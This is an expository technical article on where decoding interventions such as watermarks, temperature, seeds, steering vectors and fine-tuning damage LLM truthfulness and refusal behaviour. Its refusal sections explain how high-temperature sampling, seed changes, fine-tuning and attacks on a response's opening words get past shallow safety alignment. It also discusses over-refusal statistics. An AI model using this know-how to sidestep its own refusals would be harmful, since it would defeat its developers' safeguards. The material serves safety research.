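# Where in a Response Interventions Do the Most Damage to Truthfulness and Refusals

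## How a model chooses each token and what an intervention changes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a response one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Developers and researchers often change how a model picks tokens, whether to mark text as machine-made, get more varied answers, push the model toward some behaviour or train it for a new job. The changed response usually reads as fluently as before, but it can give a wrong date or help with a crime when the original model would have refused. Whether this happens may depend on which tokens the change affects.

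### From prefix to next token

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it works from the prefix, meaning everything it has so far: the prompt and whatever part of the response already exists. From the prefix it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included, so a function with the name softmax turns the whole list into probabilities that add up to one:

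pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the model's operator can set. At T = 1, the temperature drops out of the formula.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service model has four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. With the same logits, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 86.9%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that probability to 45.3% and raises the probability of denying the request to 7.9%, about four times its value at temperature 1.

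Once a model has computed a probability for each possible next token, it still has to choose one. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) separates reshaping the distribution, as temperature does, from drawing a token from it, though most accounts treat the two as one operation. Drawing a token is equivalent to picking a random point on a line of length one, where each token has a segment as long as its probability. Greedy decoding instead takes the token with the longest segment. The Gumbel-max method is another way to make the random draw. It adds an independent random number from a standard Gumbel distribution to each logit and takes the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

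The chosen token then joins the prefix, and the model repeats the computation for the next token. In ordinary generation the chosen token is never removed, so all later probabilities depend on it. A change at one position can therefore do its harm at a later one. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model whose implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the model is almost certain to produce at least one of them, and Aboulalaâ claims that a single one derails everything after it. That is too strong as a general rule, since an odd adjective seldom ruins a paragraph.

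### Entropy, margin and divergence

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The margin measures something else, namely how far the right token leads. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, a study of factual errors in watermarked text, define it as the logit of the token that the evidence supports minus the logit of its strongest rival:

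margin = z(right) − max z(other)

At temperature 1, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A third quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much an altered distribution Q differs from the original P: D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

Suppose two positions have only two candidate tokens each. At the first, the right token has probability 0.99 and its rival 0.01, so the entropy is −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01), about 0.056, and the margin is ln 99, about 4.60. At the second, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.673, close to the two-token maximum of 0.693, and the margin is ln 1.5, about 0.41. The table also shows the effects of raising the temperature to 2 and of adding 2 to the rival's logit.

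| | Nearly certain position | Close position |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, right token and rival | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Entropy | 0.056 | 0.673 |
| Margin | 4.60 | 0.41 |
| Right token's probability at temperature 2 | 0.909 | 0.551 |
| Right token's probability with 2 added to the rival's logit | 0.931 | 0.169 |
| KL divergence caused by that addition | 0.042 | 0.469 |

Adding to the rival's logit does the most harm at the close position, where the right token goes from most likely to unlikely. Raising the temperature does more harm at the nearly certain position, where it lowers the right token's probability by about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 at the close one. So a position that is fairly safe from one intervention may not be safe from another.

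With two candidate tokens, low entropy and a large margin go together when the model favors the right one. When the model is confidently wrong, entropy is still low but the margin is negative. For example, if the right token has probability 0.01 and its rival has 0.99, the entropy is 0.056 and the margin is −4.60. Entropy can be computed from the probabilities alone, but computing the margin also requires knowing which token is right.

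### Four kinds of intervention

An intervention is any change to how a model's tokens get chosen. The four kinds below enter the computation at different points.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that lets someone identify the text later. Some watermarks change the logits. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one that adds a constant to the logits of a pseudo-randomly selected part of the vocabulary. Others leave the logits unchanged and replace the random numbers used to draw each token with numbers computed from a secret key. These preserve the model's probabilities on average over all keys, but Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) point out in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* that each response is still one particular sequence of tokens, which can be a worse one.

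Sampling settings include temperature, which divides the logits, and truncation rules. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Either rule is equivalent to setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses at temperature 2.0 to prompts that seven models refuse under greedy decoding. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still coherent refusals. Some of the rest may be garbled text, which poses little danger. But with ten responses per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

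The seed, the number that starts the random generator, affects only the random draw of each token. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), changing only the seed flipped the outcome between refusal and compliance on 12–24% of prompts at temperature 1.0, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, the outcome still flipped on 5–12% of prompts, so part of the instability comes from rounding in the hardware and errors by the automated judge.

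A steering vector is added to activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between the prefix and the logits. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) builds one by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in which answer option they contain, recording the activations, and averaging the differences. Steering then replaces an activation h with h + m·v, where v is the resulting direction and m sets the strength. The logits are computed from the last activations, so steering changes them too, but a vector added at an early layer passes through many further operations first, which makes its effect on any single token hard to predict. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a refusal direction made models refuse prompts that they otherwise accepted. The effect was large in Llama models, moderate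 in Qwen and smaller in Gemma.

Fine-tuning is further training on a selected set of examples. It changes the weights, the network's stored parameters, so it can shift the logits at every position of every response. The effect depends on what the examples contain. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on examples that include both a refusal statement and its rationale with training on the rationale alone. Leaving out the statement reduced refusals of harmless requests, with no systematic loss of safety on four further sets of harmful requests, including jailbreaks.

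### What counts as damage

Damage here means a worse outcome than the same model would have produced without the intervention. It takes three forms. A true answer can become false, as in an example from Ye and colleagues where the supplied document gives a meeting date of May 12 and the watermarked response gives May 21. The model can comply with a harmful request it would otherwise have properly refused. It can also refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. Verma and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program.

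Measuring any of these requires pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the intervention and one without. A flip is a change of outcome within a pair, and it can go in either direction. Ye and colleagues therefore calculate the net loss, which is the share of answers that turn from true to false minus the share that turn from false to true. This is the right figure for overall accuracy, but it can hide many flips. If 5% of answers flip in each direction, the net loss is zero even though one answer in ten has changed its truth value.

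Over-refusal belongs in the same count as lost refusals because a model that refuses everything never loses a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, make the point precisely with signal detection theory, a method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe ones. Then

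d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better, and a lower c means that the model is readier to refuse anything. Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56. An intervention raises the first figure to 95%. If d′ has not moved, the second figure must have risen to about 18%. Anyone who looked only at the unsafe requests would report an improvement in safety, when all that changed was the willingness to refuse.

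This is roughly what Gupta and Tanwisuth found when they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, across 13 models. A system prompt changes the prefix and isn't one of the four interventions, but the same arithmetic applies. The type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in c that other factors didn't explain, and 8% of the equivalent variation in d′. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, though three of the models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

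A model's over-refusal rate is a poor guide to its harmful compliance rate when comparing different models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Making a single model more cautious can still lower harmful compliance while raising over-refusal. Models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and those differences can hide this trade-off in comparisons between models.

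Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refuses more in the same tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and makes fewer unnecessary refusals, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Over-refusal is still a drawback, though whether it is as bad as harmful compliance surely depends on the request. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe from the company's point of view.

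Kirchenbauer and colleagues had reason to expect their watermark to do little damage. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is almost certain because its logit is far above the rest, so adding a constant to other logits has little effect. The watermark mainly affects choices where many continuations are about equally good. On that reasoning, wrong tokens would do harm where entropy is low, and a mild watermark mostly leaves those places unchanged. But a close call between "big" and "large", which is harmless either way, can have exactly the same entropy as one between May 12 and May 21, where the wrong choice could be a factual error. This leaves open whether the damage depends on where in the response the change falls, and whether anyone can recognise the vulnerable places in advance.

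## What one changed token can cost

Entropy describes only the choice of the next token, but the harm depends on what follows it, so measuring damage requires a second number. Let V(s) be the probability that the final response is good if the original model continues from the prefix s. Depending on the outcome under study, "good" can mean true, properly refused, or helpful to someone with a harmless request. The stake at a position is how much V depends on the next token. For example, the stake is 0.8 if V is 0.9 after "May 12" and 0.1 after "May 21", but zero if V is 0.9 after both "big" and "large".

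### Dividing the loss among positions

With V in hand, the damage from any intervention divides exactly among the positions of a response. Call the original model p and the altered model q, and write p(v|s) and q(v|s) for the probabilities they give to token v after prefix s. The prompt alone is s₀, and sₜ is the prompt plus the first t tokens of the response. The total loss is the original model's chance of a good response minus the altered model's chance, and it equals

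Loss = Σₜ E_q [ Σᵥ (p(v|sₜ) − q(v|sₜ)) · V(sₜ + v) ]

Here sₜ + v is the prefix with token v added, and E_q is an average over the prefixes that the altered model writes.

The proof needs two facts about V. Once a response is complete, after at most T tokens, V is 1 if the response is good and 0 if it is bad. The altered model's chance of success is therefore the average of V(s_T) over its own responses. Before that point, V is the average of its possible next values, weighted by the original model's probabilities:

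V(s) = Σᵥ p(v|s) · V(s + v)

The original model's chance of success is V(s₀), so the loss is V(s₀) − E_q[V(s_T)]. Adding and subtracting V at every position in between turns this into a sum of steps:

Loss = E_q [ (V(s₀) − V(s₁)) + (V(s₁) − V(s₂)) + … + (V(s_T₋₁) − V(s_T)) ]

The sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last terms. In a single step, V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁), the first term equals Σᵥ p(v|sₜ)·V(sₜ + v) by the averaging rule. The altered model picks the next token, so the second term has the average value Σᵥ q(v|sₜ)·V(sₜ + v). Subtracting the two gives the formula, which is exact however different the two models are.

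The result comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, where it is called the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any process in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and later rewards count for less. Text generation is a simple case in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward comes at the end (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026). Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves the version for processes of limited length as an exercise. *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) states the lemma as a difference in probabilities multiplied by a value, the form used above. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies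 the telescoping to prefixes and tokens to show that a new model is at least as good as an old one if, at every prefix, its choices are on average no worse.

The formula counts a loss at the position where V falls, which may come well before the visible mistake. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, gives an example in which a small model's estimated chance of solving a problem dropped from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. The arithmetic error, a wrongly computed 443, occurred at a different token. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its work, and its estimated chance rose to 80%.

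The formula also averages over prefixes that the altered model writes. Taking the original model's responses instead, and checking how the intervention would shift each token, gives an approximation. Kakade and Langford's analysis shows that if the altered model departs from the original with a small probability α at each step, the error of this approximation grows only with α². For a strong intervention the error can be large, because the altered model reaches prefixes that the original rarely writes. Exchanging p and q in the proof gives an exact formula for the original model's prefixes, but V must then be the chance of a good response when the altered model continues.

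### Shift and stake

At any prefix the differences p(v|s) − q(v|s) add up to zero, since both sets of probabilities add up to one. Raising V by the same amount for every token therefore changes nothing, and only differences in V matter. With two candidate tokens, one right and one wrong, the loss at a position is

(q(wrong) − p(wrong)) × (V(right) − V(wrong))

The loss at a position with two candidate tokens is the shift in probability times the stake, so if either is zero, the loss is zero. With more than two candidates, the loss is at most the total probability moved times the gap between the best and worst V.

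*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined how models begin their answers to problems that a program can check. Correctness changed little between likely and very unlikely first tokens. In one case, the nineteenth and twentieth most probable openers, "Convert" and "Initially", led to the same correct answer as the top two. This result doesn't cover refusals, where the opening words may matter far more.

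An intervention can also help by shifting the model toward better tokens, which makes the loss negative. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in models' activations that favors generally common tokens. Weakening that direction improved a small Llama model's results on school math problems, and strengthening it made the results worse.

Small losses can add up across tokens. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) applies the lemma to a system that chooses which of several models supplies each token. The total loss stays negligible only if the loss per token shrinks faster than the response grows. A loss of 0.1 percentage points at each of 300 positions could total 30 points, even though no single position looks dangerous.

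### Bounded changes and forced ones

The two positions from the earlier table show how the kind of intervention matters. The two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at the first position, and 0.6 and 0.4 at the second. Adding 2 to the wrong token's logit multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4, which raises its probability from 1% to about 7% at the first position and from 40% to about 83% at the second. If the stake is 0.8 at both, the loss is about 5 percentage points at the first and 34 at the second. But if the close choice is between "big" and "large", its stake is zero, and the change does harm only at the nearly certain position.

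A bonus of limited size can do only limited damage. If a bonus δ goes to a token, or to any group of tokens, the most probability it can move is

(e^(δ/2) − 1) / (e^(δ/2) + 1)

Adding δ = 2 to a wrong token's logit can raise its probability by at most 46 percentage points, from 27% to 73%. The probabilities change less when the model is nearly certain of the next token, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues relied on this protection for their watermark.

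A ban removes that protection. It sets a token's logit to minus infinity, so the token loses all its probability, however large its lead. Banning the right token therefore moves 99 points at the nearly certain position and 60 at the close one. With a stake of 0.8 at both, the losses are 79 and 48 points, whereas the bonus caused the larger loss at the close position. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a simpler, "hard" watermark, which bans a pseudo-random half of the vocabulary at each step. They rejected it because it can ban "Obama" straight after "Barack". Forcing a token amounts to banning all the others, so it has the same effect as a ban.

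A watermark favors tokens at random, so it helps the right one about as often as the wrong one. The table shows the change in the right token's probability, in percentage points. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the bonus or ban is equally likely to fall on either of the two candidates.

| Intervention | Nearly certain position | Close position |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 2 to the wrong token | −5.9 | −43.1 |
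| Ban on the right token | −99.0 | −60.0 |
| Bonus of 2 to either token, average | −2.5 | −5.7 |
| Ban on either token, average | −49.0 | −10.0 |

At the close position, the random bonus causes an average loss of under 6 points, because a 32-point gain in one case offsets most of a 43-point loss in the other. Many individual responses could still flip, in both directions. The random ban is far worse at the nearly certain position, where it can lower the score a great deal but barely raise it.

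Top-p sampling with p at 0.9 is a mild form of token ban, because the tokens it removes have a combined probability of at most 10%. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) tests harsher bans. It forbids one token throughout a benchmark, measures the change in accuracy, and repeats this for 200 candidate tokens. The paper calls a token a "strong pillar" if banning it lowers accuracy by at least one percentage point, and it describes such effects as rare. Each measurement combines the effects of banning a token everywhere it would have appeared, so it cannot show which of those places mattered.

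Low entropy at a position limits what a bounded bonus can do there, but it doesn't protect against a ban. It also doesn't indicate how much damage a changed token would do.

### Estimating the stake by resampling

The probabilities p and q can be read directly from the models, but V has to be estimated. This is done by adding one candidate token to a prefix, letting the original model finish the response many times, and counting how often the result is good. Repeating this with a different token in the same place gives a second estimate, and the difference between the two is the stake. Kakade and Langford estimate values in much the same way, by restarting from a chosen state, picking an action and continuing. They present the ability to restart as a strong assumption, but restarting is easy with a language model because anyone who can run the model can feed the prefix back in.

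Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested this systematically in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 30 examples from each of seven tasks, which covered reasoning puzzles, mathematics, factual questions and short stories. For each example, they first generated one response by greedy decoding. At every position in it, they tried each token that was among the ten most probable and had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The resulting curve for each response shows how the probabilities of the possible answers change from token to token.

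In many cases the curve stayed flat and then jumped. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until about the 35th token, when the model wrote "Mia", the start of the name Mia Sara. From there nearly all continuations ended in the wrong answer. Other jumps came at unremarkable tokens, such as an opening parenthesis. Bigelow and colleagues call the tokens where these jumps happen forking tokens.

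They used a statistical model to detect the jumps. It found at least one in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of responses to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 27% of responses to school mathematics problems, and none of the responses to a simple coin-flipping puzzle. They also estimated how likely a sampled response was to avoid every token that would substantially change the distribution of answers, and the averages ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks. The evidence that forks exist is much stronger than the evidence about how common they are, because the two measures had almost no correlation with each other. The coin-flipping puzzle, for example, had no jumps but scored only 20% on the second measure.

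The test is also limited because it counts any change of answer as a fork, even a change from wrong to right. And because it skips tokens with a probability below 5%, it never tries a 1% token at a position where the model is nearly certain. It therefore measures the effects of token changes that ordinary sampling is likely to produce, but misses those that banning a token could cause.

Following V along a single response does not fill that gap. Since V(s) is an average over the possible next tokens, the token c that the response actually contains can lower it only so far:

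V(s) − V(s + c) ≤ 1 − p(c|s)

If the model gave c a probability of 0.99, V can fall by at most one percentage point at that step, even if the stake there is very large. Only swapping in an unlikely token would reveal that stake. Bigelow and colleagues found that a token's probability hardly predicted whether their statistical model marked a jump there, and that many of the clearest jumps fell on probable tokens. The same inequality rules out a large jump at a token with probability close to 1, so any that the statistical model marked there was either fitted noise or a nearby jump placed slightly wrong.

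### Noise, cost and later work

Noise is a serious problem for this method. With 30 continuations and a true V of 0.5, the standard error is 9 percentage points for one token's estimate and 13 for the difference between two tokens. Reducing the error of the difference to 1 point would take about 5,000 continuations per token. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters and 100 general-knowledge questions, using 200 continuations per candidate token and nearly two billion tokens in total. Most of the small fluctuations turned out to be sampling error, which shrank with the square root of the number of samples, but the sharp jumps at forking points remained.

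V is mostly flat between forks, so averaging over neighboring positions saves a good deal of sampling. Averaging and testing only some positions cut the sampling to about an eighth, with a small increase in error. But averaging stopped helping at larger forks and was slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest, which matter most here. Testing only every sixteenth token missed almost all the forks.

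Ko and colleagues ran seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on 230 mathematics problems and sampled 64 continuations from every token of every response. They defined a cliff token as one where the estimated chance of a correct answer falls by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error, in practice at least 18 points. They found 709 such tokens in 358 of the 1,610 responses. About a third of those 358 responses still reached the right answer.

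Their best evidence comes from deleting a cliff token and letting the model continue from just before it. For 21 wrong responses by Llama-3.1-8B to school mathematics problems, new continuations were correct 60% of the time when the first cliff token was deleted and 23% of the time when it was kept. These continuations were separate from the samples used to find the cliffs, so noise in the detection cannot explain the gap.

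Sampling error probably explains some of the other cliffs. Between 9% and 48% of them, depending on the model, fell on the most probable token at positions with entropy below 0.056, which means the token's probability was above 99%. Ko and colleagues treat these as a separate, "deterministic" type of failure. But V can fall by at most one point at such a token, and the detection rule required a drop of 18. Unless the continuations were sampled with different probabilities from those reported, these drops must be almost entirely sampling error. Some false alarms are expected when testing hundreds of thousands of tokens. Changing a nearly certain token could still do damage, because the alternatives may lead to very different outcomes.

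These tests have stayed small because they take so much computation. Bigelow and colleagues' first study used about a million tokens per response, or roughly $2 at the time. Sampling N continuations at each of T positions takes about NT²/2 tokens, which comes to 8 million for a 500-token response with 64 continuations per position. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours of processor time on A100 chips. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a search that needs less computation because it repeatedly halves the response to find large changes in the chance of success. It can miss a fall followed by a recovery, because it compares only the ends of each stretch. Most of the sampling might also be avoidable, since *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that activations partway through a model's reasoning already carry information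 about what the model will do later.

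## The opening words of a refusal

Finding a decisive position by resampling takes a lot of compute, because researchers don't know beforehand where in the response to look. Refusals are easier to study because most begin with one of a few stock phrases. Researchers can write the opening for the model and see what follows.

### What safety training changes

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, and it will often answer a harmful request. Developers then train it further on how to respond to users, which includes refusing some requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that this safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, and called the result shallow safety alignment.

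The benchmark has 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

These phrases could merely reflect a decision that the model makes in some other way. To test this, Qi and colleagues gave the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows the share of harmful responses.

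| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the safety-trained versions gave harmful responses to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. So supplying a few opening words made the base models about as safe as the trained ones on this benchmark. If we count any harmless response as good, the longest opening raised V for the base Llama model from 31% to 98%.

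The test shows that the opening words are enough to make a base model complete a refusal. A base model that always started with "I apologize, but I cannot" would presumably refuse harmless requests too, so safety training has to teach the model which requests call for the phrase, as well as the phrase itself. The test also covers only base models, whereas most interventions apply to trained ones. Attacks that keep a safety-trained model from opening with a refusal often succeed, so the opening words matter a lot in trained models too.

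Qi and colleagues then measured where training had changed the probabilities. They paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At every position k of that answer they computed

D( p_trained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

where x is the request, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the answer so far, and D is the KL divergence. In both model families, it was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

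Since the prefixes come from harmful answers, the low values later on mean that once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leaves all the later probabilities at one. The whole answer then has probability zero, but changing the model's first token to the harmful one would make it produce the rest.

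Ordinary fine-tuning can undo a change this narrow. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, its share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a constraint that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's, the share rose only to 3.2%. The same fine-tuning barely affected Gemma, whose share rose from 1.8% to 2.0%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, is rightly cautious, describing the evidence for shallow alignment as compatible with the hypothesis "in selected models and settings". It adds that this evidence doesn't show that later training affects only style.

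### Why the change stays near the start

Qi and colleagues give two reasons, one for each common training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses, and the people who write example refusals decline in the first sentence, hardly ever after half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model gets a score for responses it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for how it would continue from one.

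A third reason concerns the refusals used in training. These can be hundreds of tokens long, and the model is trained on every token, yet most of the change is at the start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how much the model can learn from each token.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which for a single token y of an example is −ln p(y). The gradient, the slope of the loss that training follows downhill, has a simple form for each logit:

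∂(−ln p(y)) / ∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i is the token y, and pᵢ for every other token

Training pushes up the logit of y with a strength of 1 − p(y). If the base model gives the "I" that opens a refusal a probability of 2%, the push is 0.98. If it gives a later word a probability of 99%, the push is only 0.01.

Lyu and colleagues base their proof on an assumption they call autoregressive consistency. For any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this for both refusals and harmful answers, so once either kind of response has begun, the base model can predict the rest almost perfectly.

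The next step is a bound on the softmax Jacobian, the table A of how much each probability changes when each logit changes. Its entries are Aᵢⱼ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. The size of the table, ‖A‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. All the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so squaring them can't make their sum larger:

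‖A‖² ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − p(y)² < 2ε

The last inequality holds because p(y) is above 1 − ε. Changes to the weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If the logits change at a rate of at most C with respect to the weights, the probabilities change at a rate of at most C√(2ε), and the gradient of the loss at that token is at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). When ε is tiny, later tokens contribute almost nothing to training. Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to many training steps and to direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

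Lyu and colleagues also checked their assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off at around 0.5. The researchers call this a soft analogue of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible.

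It is still far from what the proof needs. ‖A‖ is never more than 0.5, a value it reaches when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. The bound √(2ε) is therefore useful only when the next token has a probability above 87.5%. At 50%, the bound is 1, which is already above the maximum. The number of tokens also matters. A refusal with 300 later tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a combined push of 3, about as much as a few opening tokens could supply. If the average probability is 50%, the combined push is 150.

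The explanation can still hold, because pushes from different examples can cancel. Averaged over many examples with the same prefix, the gradient on logit i is pᵢ − dᵢ, where dᵢ is the share of examples in which token i comes next. Suppose half the example refusals continue with "request" and half with "question", and the base model gives each word 50%. Each example pushes with a strength of 0.5, but the pushes cancel and the model doesn't change. The pushes on later tokens therefore cancel if the base model's probabilities match the examples, even if the model is uncertain which token comes next. The test with supplied openings suggests a rough match, since the base models did continue those openings as refusals. The probabilities don't match at the first token, because the base model tends to start answering while the examples all start refusing.

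The proof for many training steps works only if the learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows, which caps how far the weights can move in total. It also assumes that the model learns the early tokens successfully. An earlier analysis, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), likewise traces shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early tokens and weaken later in the response. The general account is therefore plausible, even though the theorem describes a much simpler model than the ones Lyu and colleagues measured.

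If this account is right, the change should move with the decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request, state a decision and then reply. The model's divergence from a counterpart without the safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and very low divergence on general prompts. So the concentration in the first few words comes from training on responses that refuse there, and other kinds of training can produce other patterns.

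### How predictable the opening is

In most models the opening is also highly predictable. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests. Every refusal began with "I"; 96% began with "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% with "I apologize". Gu and colleagues call these first tokens safety trigger tokens.

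In a larger sample of 72 refusals per model, "I" was the first word in 87.5% of Llama's refusals and 86.1% of those from Vicuna-7B, an older open model. "As" and "It" opened the rest. In a later version of the study, "I" opened every refusal by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the pattern isn't limited to small or old models. The figures cover only refusals, however, and a model can start every refusal with "I" even when it is still uncertain whether it will refuse.

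In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured entropy directly. They gave four models 1,000 prompts designed to get past refusals and averaged the entropy over all the tokens of each response.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

Refusals had low entropy from the first token onward, while harmful responses had higher and more variable entropy throughout. Words that express refusal or name a risk, such as "cannot" and "illegal", had the lowest entropy, and words that signal willingness to help had the highest.

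At the first position there is no response yet, so any gap in entropy must come from the prompts. Entropy there was fairly low for prompts that led to a refusal and higher for those that led to a harmful response. This suggests that refusing and complying are close in probability at the opening mainly for requests the model already refuses unreliably, and an intervention that shifts probabilities a little would do most of its damage on those. It also fits Howard and colleagues' result at a temperature of 2.0, where most responses to firmly refused prompts were still refusals.

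The entropies of harmful responses and refusals overlap a good deal. Their means differ by about one standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.58 for Llama-3.2-3B. If entropy were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen harmful response would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen refusal about 76% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Llama-3.2-3B.

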